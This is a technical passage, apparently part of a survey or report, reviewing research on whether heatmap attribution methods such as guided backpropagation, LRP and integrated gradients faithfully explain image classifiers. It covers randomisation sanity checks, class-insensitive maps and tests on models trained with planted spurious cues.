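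### Guided backpropagation partly redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why a network full of random numbers can produce such a clear picture. They start with one convolutional layer of many random filters, followed by a layer of random output weights. A filter *w* responds to an image patch *y* only if their product *w·y* is positive, so each filter that responds is at least slightly similar to the patch. When many such filters are averaged, their differences cancel and what they have in common remains:

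E[*w* if *w·y* > 0, otherwise 0] = (c/√2π) × *y*/‖*y*‖

Here E is the average over random filters, *c* is the standard deviation of the weights, and ‖*y*‖ is the length of the patch treated as a vector. The right-hand side is a rescaled copy of the patch.

In the true gradient, each responding filter contributes a copy of the image patch multiplied by the filter's output weight. Random output weights are negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation deletes the negative signals, so the remaining copies add up and the map reproduces the photograph regardless of which class it is supposed to explain.

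The averaging works best with small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 colour pixels are enough for an error below 0.1. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient gave noise. Both gave noise in a random fully connected network, where each unit takes in the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network did not produce as clear a picture as a convolutional network with 64 filters.

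Training changes the map somewhat. The first-layer filters of a trained network respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, and higher convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. When they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected ones, the map stayed almost the same. When they randomised only the first convolutional layer, the map became blurry. When they randomised all the weights, it showed every fine detail of the photograph, including the background.

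Guided backpropagation maps therefore contain some information about the convolutional layers, particularly the early ones, but almost none about the layers that combine the detected patterns into a decision. A clean background in such a map results from training, but it is not evidence that the classifier ignores the background when choosing a label.

### Rules that pass back only positive relevance

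LRP, which divides up the output layer by layer, and several related methods can fail for another reason. In one popular version of LRP, only positive contributions count:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ / Σₕ (aₕwₕₖ)⁺

where ⁺ means that negative numbers become zero. Suppose each layer has two units. The first lower unit receives 80% of the relevance of the first upper unit and 30% of the relevance of the second, and the second lower unit receives the rest. The table shows how the relevance is divided after it has passed down through several such layers.

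| Layers passed | All relevance starts in the first unit | All relevance starts in the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 5 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.58, 0.42) |
| 10 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) |

The starting point represents what the top layer decides. After ten layers, it has no visible effect on the heatmap, so an assessor could randomise the top layer and get the same map.

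Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form *cγ*ᵀ for two vectors *c* and *γ*. Multiplying it by any vector *v* gives (*γ*ᵀ*v*)*c*, which always points along *c*. The top layers can therefore change only the size of the result, and software removes that difference when it rescales the map for display. Products of matrices with negative entries need not approach rank one, so negative relevance helps preserve what the top layers contribute.

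They tested the prediction on 200 images for each of three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, by starting with random relevance at the top of the network and propagating it down to the pixels. Under most of the modified rules, two unrelated random starts ended with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The methods that converged included the common versions of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. In the weight randomisation test on VGG-16, the converging methods' maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) to the original maps close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had random weights.

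Two methods in this family did not converge. One was the basic LRP rule, which counts negative as well as positive contributions and, in ordinary ReLU networks without biases, gives the same result as gradient times input. The other was DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as they pass back through the network. Removing this interaction made DeepLIFT converge like the others, which is good evidence that the interaction had prevented convergence.

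Many LRP users now apply the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues also tested this combination. On VGG-16, randomisation did change the maps, but mainly by making whole areas brighter or dimmer, while the fine detail within them stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the convergence remained. An assessor who receives an LRP map of a pedestrian therefore needs to know which rule the developer used in each layer.

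The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which deletes signals selectively at each step and so can't be written as a fixed chain of matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a theory that covers both guided backpropagation and the LRP rules, without requiring non-negative matrices. The theory gives a more unified explanation of the earlier failures but doesn't overturn any of the findings.

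### Multiplying by the input

Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, which doesn't depend on the model's weights. With a black baseline, this difference is zero across the black background of an MNIST image, so any non-zero scores must lie on the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues suspected that multiplying by the input kept the maps looking the same, and showed that an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect by computing integrated gradients with and without the multiplier. As they randomised an Inception network from the top down, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third step on, while the maps with it still showed the object. They used only ten images,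 but the difference was large, with the SSIM without the multiplier almost half of the SSIM with it.

They also tested BERT, a language model, in a version that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The scores from both versions of integrated gradients changed as soon as they randomised the top layer. BERT takes in each word as hundreds of numbers, and the software adds up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word, so the positive and negative effects of the multiplier mostly cancel. The same method can therefore look insensitive to the weights on photographs but sensitive to them on text.

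Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the map with and without the multiplier. This takes little computation, and for a street scene it would show how much of a pedestrian's outline comes from the photograph itself. However, without the multiplier, the scores no longer add up to the change in output, a property that was one of the main arguments for integrated gradients.

### Object detectors

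Most of this work used classifiers, but a car's perception system usually relies on detectors. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, repeated the test on Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0, three detectors trained on everyday photographs. They computed heatmaps for a detected object's class and for each coordinate of its bounding box, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each.

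They compared the maps by SSIM and also scored them by eye. A method gained points if randomising the weights changed the map's texture or range of values. It lost points if the map from the random detector looked like edges, contained artefacts or still highlighted only the object in question. Higher scores in the table mean that the maps were more sensitive to the weights.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
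|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The choice of detector affected the test results more than the choice of attribution method. Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. On this detector, guided backpropagation, which had failed the test on classifiers, is therefore the same as the ordinary gradient, which had passed. In Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern across the guided backpropagation maps. The pattern shifted, but SSIM remained high because the checkerboards were so similar.

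Padmanabhan and colleagues reach two different conclusions about these maps. In discussing their results, they write that all the methods pass because every map changed in some way. In their conclusion, they write that only EfficientDet-D0's maps pass and that SSD's maps are insensitive to the weights. They did not decide in advance how much a map must change to pass, and they looked at only 15 images, so the study can't settle which detectors are safe to explain this way. It does show that a developer can't assume a result for a classifier also holds for a detector, or that a result for one detector holds for another.

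### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images in the original test made attribution methods too likely to fail. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may well respond to the digit, and a good map of the trained network would highlight it too. The two maps could then look alike even though both are correct. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object in the middle of the frame.

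They designed tasks in which a trained network has to use only part of the picture. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit pictures, and trained one network to name the shape and a second to name the digit. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

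Guided backpropagation passed on all three tasks. With the photographs of the espresso and the baboon, the maps from a random network and from a network not trained on the task highlighted both photographs, while the map from the trained network highlighted the espresso. Ordinary gradients did the same. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

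Their objection to the images is sound, and it applies to crops from street scenes, which often contain one centred pedestrian. But their evidence is a few example maps that they judged by eye, without similarity scores. They also compared fully trained networks with fully random ones, and did not randomise the top layers alone. Nie and colleagues found that training the convolutional layers changes a guided backpropagation map. When a network learns to separate espressos from baboons, those layers may stop responding to baboons, and the map would then show that change. The results are therefore compatible with a method that depends on the lower layers and ignores the top ones.

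### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a more basic problem. For two maps A and B, the SSIM of a patch is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the average score in the patch, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The test treats a low value as good, because it means that the map changed. If A and B are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks to

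C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

With variances of 0.04 and C₂ = 0.001, for example, this is about 0.012. The first factor can't exceed 1, so the SSIM is almost zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose expected covariance is not negative, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected SSIM. A program that ignores the network and outputs new random noise every time would therefore get the best possible score. In the original calibration, comparisons with random noise had already given values close to zero.

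The problem affects real methods because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so sharply from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. Gradient heatmaps may score well on the randomisation test partly because of this noise rather than because they contain information about the model, and SSIM can't distinguish between these causes.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each map, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions one after another and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP had the worst results on the randomisation test, but blurring the regions they scored highest lowered confidence more than blurring those chosen by gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

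This doesn't show that guided backpropagation explains the classifier's decision. In a photograph with a single object, a map that traces the object will usually cover what the classifier uses, whether or not the map depends on the top layers. Blurred patches are also unlike anything in the training data. Five of the paper's authors helped to develop LRP, whose common versions fail the randomisation test, but this doesn't affect the proof about SSIM.

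### When a map should stay partly the same

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. Write the network as *f(x) = g(φ(x))*, where *φ* is the lower part with its trained weights and *g* is the upper part. If *φ* doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of *g* can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after *g* is randomised. In one example, they randomised the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth, and in the LRP map the surface of a lake stayed unimportant and the outline of a fish stayed visible.

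Strong signals also tend to stay strong when they pass through random weights. If one group of units has activations at least ten times as high as another group of the same size, and the next layer has random weights, the chance that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution to a unit is at most about 3%. The same parts of a heatmap can therefore stay bright after randomisation because the random network does respond most to those parts of the image.

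In some networks, randomising a layer barely changes the output. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the result. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top, the logits before and after were clearly correlated, because most of the signal had bypassed the random layer. The LRP map hardly changed either, as it should when the model still behaves much as before.

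This argument does not justify a map that stays the same when the output has changed completely. When random numbers replace the final layer of a classifier, the score for "pedestrian" becomes an arbitrary mixture of the patterns detected by earlier layers. A faithful map might keep its blank areas, but it would have to assign different values, and often different signs, to the other areas.

### Repaired versions and transformers

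Binder and colleagues suggest changing the test in two ways, by leaving out pixels to which the lower layers do not respond and by removing the part of the map that comes through skip connections. Both changes require detailed knowledge of the particular network, so the test would be much less simple. Binder and colleagues recommend using the existing test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, and never to rank methods that pass.

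*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two versions of the test that are easier to apply. Smooth MPRT averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image before making the comparison, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. Efficient MPRT uses no similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, on the assumption that a random network should produce a less orderly explanation. Both address the problem with SSIM, but they still test only whether a map depends on the weights, not whether it highlights the features the model relies on.

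There is little evidence on vision transformers. Jeanneret and colleagues ran the randomisation test on their Hindered Transformer in 2025. After they randomised only the classification layer, the new map's correlation with the original was below 0.5, even with signs ignored, and it stayed roughly level as they randomised further layers. The maps clearly passed, but the researchers had designed the network to have meaningful maps, so the result doesn't carry over to an ordinary transformer.

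An ordinary vision transformer computes its attention weights before the final layer turns the class token into logits, so randomising that layer changes every logit but not the attention map. Attention rollout also stays the same because it uses only the attention weights. Both methods therefore fail the first step of cascading randomisation for any such model and any image. Transformers also have skip connections that let information bypass each block, so randomising a single block may barely change the output. A tester who does this has to check how much the output changed before drawing conclusions from a stable map.

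### What a failure and a pass establish

If randomising some of a model's weights changes its output but not the heatmap, the heatmap cannot reveal anything that depends on those weights. For example, two pedestrian classifiers could have identical lower layers, which produce one signal for people and one for zebra-crossing stripes, but different final layers. The first classifier's final layer uses only the signal for people, and the second's uses only the signal for stripes. Such pairs could easily arise, because developers often take the lower layers from an existing network and train only the top. A heatmap method that ignores the final layer draws the same map for both classifiers, so an assessor could not use it to tell which one misses a person stepping out between parked cars.

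A tester should rule out other reasons for a stable map before rejecting a method. The model's output may hardly have changed, as in ResNet-34. The picture may contain only one thing to highlight, or the display may have hidden a change of sign. Photographs with several people, vehicles and markings make a better test than tight crops. The tester should also compare the signed scores and record the change in the output alongside the change in the map. The same procedure applies to a steering network, with the steering angle in place of the logit.

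Passing the test establishes much less than failing it. Either the weights have some effect on the map, or the map contains enough noise to look different each time. A tester can check for noise by computing the map twice with the same weights, but this only catches methods that draw fresh random numbers. A picture made by scrambling the weights into coloured dots would be identical both times and still pass the randomisation test. Adding such dots to the maps from guided backpropagation would make it pass too, but the maps would be no more informative about the model.

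For this reason, if two methods both pass, a better score is not a reason to prefer one over the other. A developer who reports that Grad-CAM "passed the sanity checks" has shown at most that its maps change when the weights of the tested network are randomised.

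## Heatmaps that stay the same when the labels or the class change

A heatmap can change when random numbers replace a network's weights and still not help explain why the network chose one label over another. Readers often confuse two tests that bear on this. The label randomisation test compares the maps of two networks, one trained on true labels and one trained on shuffled labels. If the maps are alike, they do not reflect what the network learned about the labels. A class comparison uses one network and one photograph, and compares the maps for two classes. If those maps are alike, they cannot explain why the network chose one class over the other. A method that depends only on a network's lower layers, for example, could give different maps for the two networks and still give the same map for every class.

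### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the label randomisation test in 2018, together with the weight randomisation test. They shuffled the training labels of the MNIST digits and the Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained small networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Because these labels were unrelated to the pictures, the networks could reproduce them only by memorising the label of each picture, and they did no better than guessing on test pictures. A convolutional network trained on the true labels classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. The researchers then computed heatmaps of the same test pictures for the networks trained on true labels and those trained on shuffled labels.

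A network trained on shuffled labels is a subtler comparison than one with random weights. It has been fully trained and responds to real details in the pictures, but it has not learned to connect a digit's shape with its name.

| Method | What happened to its map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed, and became more disconnected |
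| Guided backpropagation | Changed visibly, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit |
| Gradient times input and integrated gradients | Changed, especially in the signs, but still traced the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who saw only the maps from gradient times input or integrated gradients could mistake them for legitimate explanations, even though the network had memorised noise.

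These maps may still be accurate about the network. Yona and Greenfeld's objection to weight randomisation applies here too, because a network can memorise MNIST pictures only by their strokes, so a faithful map would lie on the digit. It is safer to conclude that an outline of a digit is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise digits. By the same reasoning, a neat outline of a pedestrian could come from a classifier that has only memorised its training crops.

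Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the test on an object detector in 2023. They used the SSD detector and sonar images of marine debris, because retraining on a large set of everyday photographs would have taken too long. They trained one copy of the detector on random class labels and noisy box coordinates until its average precision on the training images reached 80%. All four of their heatmap methods passed, including guided backpropagation. For a chain, the maps from the two detectors highlighted different features, and for a drink carton, the map became patchy. But for another object, only the texture and the size of the scores changed, and the usual rescaling of colours hides differences in size. The researchers therefore suggest repeating the test for each class. They judged the maps by eye, so passing is only weak evidence in the methods' favour.

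### One network, two classes

The best-known example of comparing heatmaps for different classes is a figure in Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps that look essentially the same, one labelled as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other as evidence for "transverse flute". The figure is only an illustration and can't show how common the problem is. It contains one photograph, calls the heatmaps "attention maps", and doesn't name the network or the method.

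Researchers usually print only the map for the correct class, and her criticism of this practice doesn't depend on the figure. If the maps for all the other classes are identical, readers can't tell, and the printed map would look just as convincing for a model that was always wrong.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) gave systematic evidence earlier, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and computed maps for the most active output unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The maps barely differed in the deeper layers, and this held for a method much like guided backpropagation, its older relative DeConvNet, and even ordinary gradients. The maps highlighted whatever recognisable object was in the foreground, and choosing a different class didn't move them to a different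 object.

Nie and colleagues agree about guided backpropagation but not about gradients. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two classes at random, used the VGG-16 network to compute a map for each class with each method, and measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two classes' maps. Gradient maps were much further apart than guided backpropagation maps. Part of the disagreement may come from this measure, because two maps of scattered dots can look alike to a person while differing at nearly every pixel. Gradient maps were also much further apart than guided backpropagation maps in a VGG-16 with random weights, so noise can produce a large distance here, as it can in the weight randomisation test.

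Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same and showed a clear panda under both predictions.

### Why the class drops out of the map

Two inputs are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a classifier has a signal x₁ for a person and a signal x₂ for the stripes of a crossing. Each passes through a ReLU, and for positive inputs the two logits are

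pedestrian = 2x₁ − x₂

no pedestrian = x₁ − 2x₂

When both signals are 1, the logits are 1 and −1, so the classifier outputs "pedestrian". Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, and software then rescales each map so that its highest score is 1.

| | Person | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for "pedestrian" | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient for "no pedestrian" | 1 | −2 |
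| Guided backpropagation for "pedestrian", rescaled | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation for "no pedestrian", rescaled | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient of the first logit minus the second | 1 | 1 |

Both guided maps highlight the person and leave the stripes blank. But the classifier's choice depends on the difference between the logits, x₁ + x₂, so the person and the stripes count equally. If the person is removed and the stripes remain, the logits are −1 and −2, and the classifier outputs "pedestrian" for an empty crossing. An assessor who saw only the "pedestrian" map would have been reassured. If they had also seen the identical map for "no pedestrian", they would at least have known that neither map could explain the choice.

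In a real network the deletion happens at many layers. Nie and colleagues examined the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, where the weights leading to different units had very similar distributions. They argue that the guided map of any one unit in that layer is therefore nearly the same. If Fₘ is the map of unit *m*, the map of class *k* is roughly a weighted average:

mapₖ = Σₘ hₖₘFₘ / Σₘ hₖₘ

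The class affects the heatmap only through the weights hₖₘ, which can't be negative under guided backpropagation. Because the maps being averaged are nearly identical, their average is almost the same whatever the weights. Negative weights could have cancelled what the maps share and left their differences.

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found the same fault in LRP when it used rules that pass back mostly positive relevance. For each photograph, they made maps for the three most probable classes and for a random mixture of ten others, on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The maps were almost identical across classes. In photographs containing both zebras and elephants, the maps for "zebra" and for "African elephant" each highlighted both animals. This is stronger evidence than the husky example because a correct explanation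 should have separated the two animals.

They attribute the result to switches that the photograph sets before anyone picks a class. Only active units can receive relevance, and a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small area, returns relevance only to the position that supplied it. The same pixels therefore receive relevance for every class. But the switches don't determine the scores of those pixels. In the table above, both ReLUs are active for both classes, and the gradients still differ. The scores become similar under the rules that keep only positive contributions, which Sixt and colleagues proved make different starting points converge on one map.

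### Making the classes compete

Gupta and Arora (2019) noticed in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* that the maps for different classes differ in useful ways even when they look alike. Their gradient-times-input maps for a handwritten 3 all showed the 3. But in the map for "7", the positive scores fell where a 7 would have strokes, and the negative scores fell where it would not.

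Their remedy is to compute a map for every class and compare the scores at each pixel. The class under examination keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher one at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. They set all other scores to zero. They argue that scores can be compared across classes because, in a ReLU network without biases, the gradient-times-input scores for a class add up to its logit, so each score is a pixel's contribution to that logit.

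On MNIST, they trained a network to over 98% accuracy on shuffled labels. Its ordinary map still showed the digit 3, but the competitive map did not. Randomising any single layer of VGG-19 left the competitive map almost blank, while the ordinary map still showed a bird. Adding competition to LRP also removed much of the bird from its map. The evidence is mainly a few example pictures.

The maps are blank partly because ImageNet has so many classes. Gupta and Arora reason that if the gradients are random, each of *k* classes is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, so the pixel becomes zero in a given class's map with probability 1 − 1/*k*. This is 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but only 50% for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Even 50% is too high, because the estimate leaves out pixels that a class keeps by having the lowest negative score. If the two classes'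 scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, three in four pixels survive. If one logit is exactly the negative of the other, competition removes nothing. A safety-critical classifier with two outputs would therefore benefit much less from competition than the ImageNet pictures suggest.

Competition can also remove something the model relies on. In the two-input example, it turns the "pedestrian" map into (2, 0) and the "no pedestrian" map into (0, −2). The maps now differ, but the "pedestrian" map still omits the stripes. Similarly, if a person's torso scores 5.0 for "pedestrian" and 5.1 for "cyclist", it disappears from the "pedestrian" map, although the classifier might miss the person without it. Gupta and Arora leave open how best to combine the maps of all the classes.

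### Subtracting one map from another

A contrastive map subtracts the evidence for other classes. Gu and colleagues compute one LRP map for the target class and one for its opposite, such as "zebra" and "non-zebra", and keep what is left:

contrastive map = max(0, R − R_opposite)

They build the opposite either by dividing the target's score evenly among all the other classes or by reversing the signs of the target's weights in the last layer. The maps for the target and its opposite start from the same total, so their shared part tends to cancel when the second is subtracted from the first. If a person, a traffic light and a kerb score (5, 3, 2) for "pedestrian" and (3, 5, 2) for the opposite, subtracting and setting negative values to zero gives a contrastive map of (2, 0, 0).

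With this change, the "zebra" map covered only zebras and the "African elephant" map only elephants. Gu and colleagues then tested the method on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They found the highest-scoring pixel in each map, replaced a 9 × 9 patch around it with average pixel values, and recorded how far the activation for the correct class fell. A larger fall means the patch mattered more.

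| Method used to choose the patch | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes as the opposite | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Adding contrast improved LRP clearly on AlexNet and slightly on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did best. A method that ignores the class can do well on photographs with one main object, as in the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues. The zebra and elephant pictures test class sensitivity better, but Gu and colleagues give no score for them.

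Subtraction also causes problems. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive maps for similar classes still look similar, and that the maps are not meaningful for every class. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes a small network in which the penalties from two other classes reduce a relevant unit's score to zero, and the relevance ends up on the wrong input. The paper proposes a version based on the gradient of the softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities. Gupta and Arora had also tried softmax gradients and got poor maps, so the choice of contrast remains unsettled.

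A contrastive map also shows less than an ordinary one, because it includes only the evidence that favors one class over another. If the pixels showing a person raise the "pedestrian" and "cyclist" scores equally, they cancel out of the contrast. The map may then correctly highlight a bicycle wheel but leave out the evidence that a person is there, which matters more to a braking system.

### When two similar maps are both right

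Two classes can have similar maps because the network uses the same object for both. Faithful maps for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" might both cover a person's head and shoulders. The maps for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" should often cover the same person too, with positive scores in one and negative scores in the other. If the display shows absolute values, they will look identical. When a classifier has a single logit, the gradient maps for these two classes always differ only in sign, because the score for "no pedestrian" is the "pedestrian" logit with its sign reversed. The gradient maps for "steer left" and "steer right" also differ only in sign when a network outputs one steering angle.

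When the heatmaps for two classes highlight the same region, an assessor can check whether that is reasonable by erasing the region and recording both classes' logits. Suppose erasing a person lowers the "pedestrian" logit from 4 to −2 and the "cyclist" logit from 3 to −1, but leaves the "traffic light" logit at 3. It is then reasonable for the "pedestrian" and "cyclist" heatmaps to both highlight the person, but a "traffic light" heatmap that highlights the person is wrong.

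Even when the heatmaps for two classes match for a legitimate reason, they don't explain why the network chose one class over the other, because they show where the important pixels are but not what the network does with them. Rudin recommends building that information into the model. In one design she describes, the network compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and adds up the similarities to score each class. A reader can then see both where a region is and which stored example it matched. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they came from. Like the Hindered Transformer, however, they require a new training run.

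## Tests on models with a known wrong cue

Researchers can judge whether a heatmap is right only if they know what the model relies on, and nobody knows this for certain about a model trained on ordinary photographs. They therefore add a cue, such as a printed tag, to the training pictures of one class and train a model on them. They change the cue in new pictures to confirm that the model relies on it, then check whether the heatmaps reveal it. These experiments address step 3 of the inference from map to model, whether the highlighted region is what the model relies on. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and nearly all the image models in them were convolutional networks.

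### The tag in the horse photographs

The best-known success involved a cue that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. Both had excellent test scores. But on some horse photographs, the LRP map for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while the map for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

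When the researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier became much less confident, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits, rather than the heatmap, show that the classifier relied on the tag. But the researchers needed the heatmap to know where to cut, and they report that the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. Such faults are now often called Clever Hans behaviour. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face.

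The tag was easy to find for several reasons. It was small and legible, it did not overlap the horse, and it was clearly not a good reason to answer "horse". It was also common. If one horse photograph in five has a tag, a random sample of 20 has about a 1% chance of containing none. The researchers could also compare the heatmap with a second classifier's, which highlighted the horse.

The neural network had a fault of its own, which was harder to see. It accepted only square pictures, so software padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it only after spectral relevance analysis, their automated method for grouping heatmaps by similarity, sorted the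 aeroplane maps into clearly separate groups.

For the horse photographs, the same procedure produced four groups of Fisher vector maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, another hurdles and other riding equipment, and two the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Grouping lets an analyst cover thousands of maps, but a person still has to work out what the maps in a group have in common. If the model used a cue in the same way in every picture, there might be no separate group to notice.

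### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used a much larger cue, the image background. They placed every training image of a bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network labeled sky "bird" and bamboo "dog" 97% of the time.

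The researchers computed maps with 15 attribution methods for 190 pictures. They used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that put all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. Random noise scored almost zero. Under a looser standard, which weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The researchers concluded that heatmaps can reveal this kind of cue.

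The looser standard is too easy to pass. An edge detector finds the same outlines in the bamboo whether or not a dog is in front of it, so it could also score well without using the network. The stricter comparison is better evidence, although any method that spreads its scores over the background still has an advantage.

Heatmaps were much less useful for detecting another fault. The researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label and compared the maps of those pictures with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The maps were similar for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99, so they would not have helped anyone find the mislabelled pictures.

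The 2020 study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Heatmap method | Sound classifier | Classifier that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
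| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

With integrated gradients, the typical tester rated the two classifiers the same. For all three methods, most people who saw the faulty classifier said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Testers rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because those classifiers' answers were visibly wrong. A classifier that relies on a spurious cue may make no visible mistakes, so testers who judge by its answers will miss the fault.

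### Making sure that the model needs the cue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute the ideal map assumed in the birds and dogs experiment. They trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together, like a pedestrian classifier for which either a person or a crossing is enough. The 97% result shows that the background was sufficient for the output, but not that the network ignored the animal, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been right.

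To remove this doubt, they changed the labels as well as the pictures. They kept each original label with probability *r* and flipped it otherwise, and then added the cue only to pictures with the new positive label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.5 this is 50%, the same as chance. A model that scores above 95% must therefore rely on the cue for almost all of its success.

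The pictures showed pairs of bird species that are hard to tell apart. The cue was a blur, a change in brightness or hue, noisy pixels or a watermark, always confined to a known region. The researchers trained 100 networks, of which 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. For each map they calculated

share = total absolute score inside the region / total absolute score in the whole picture

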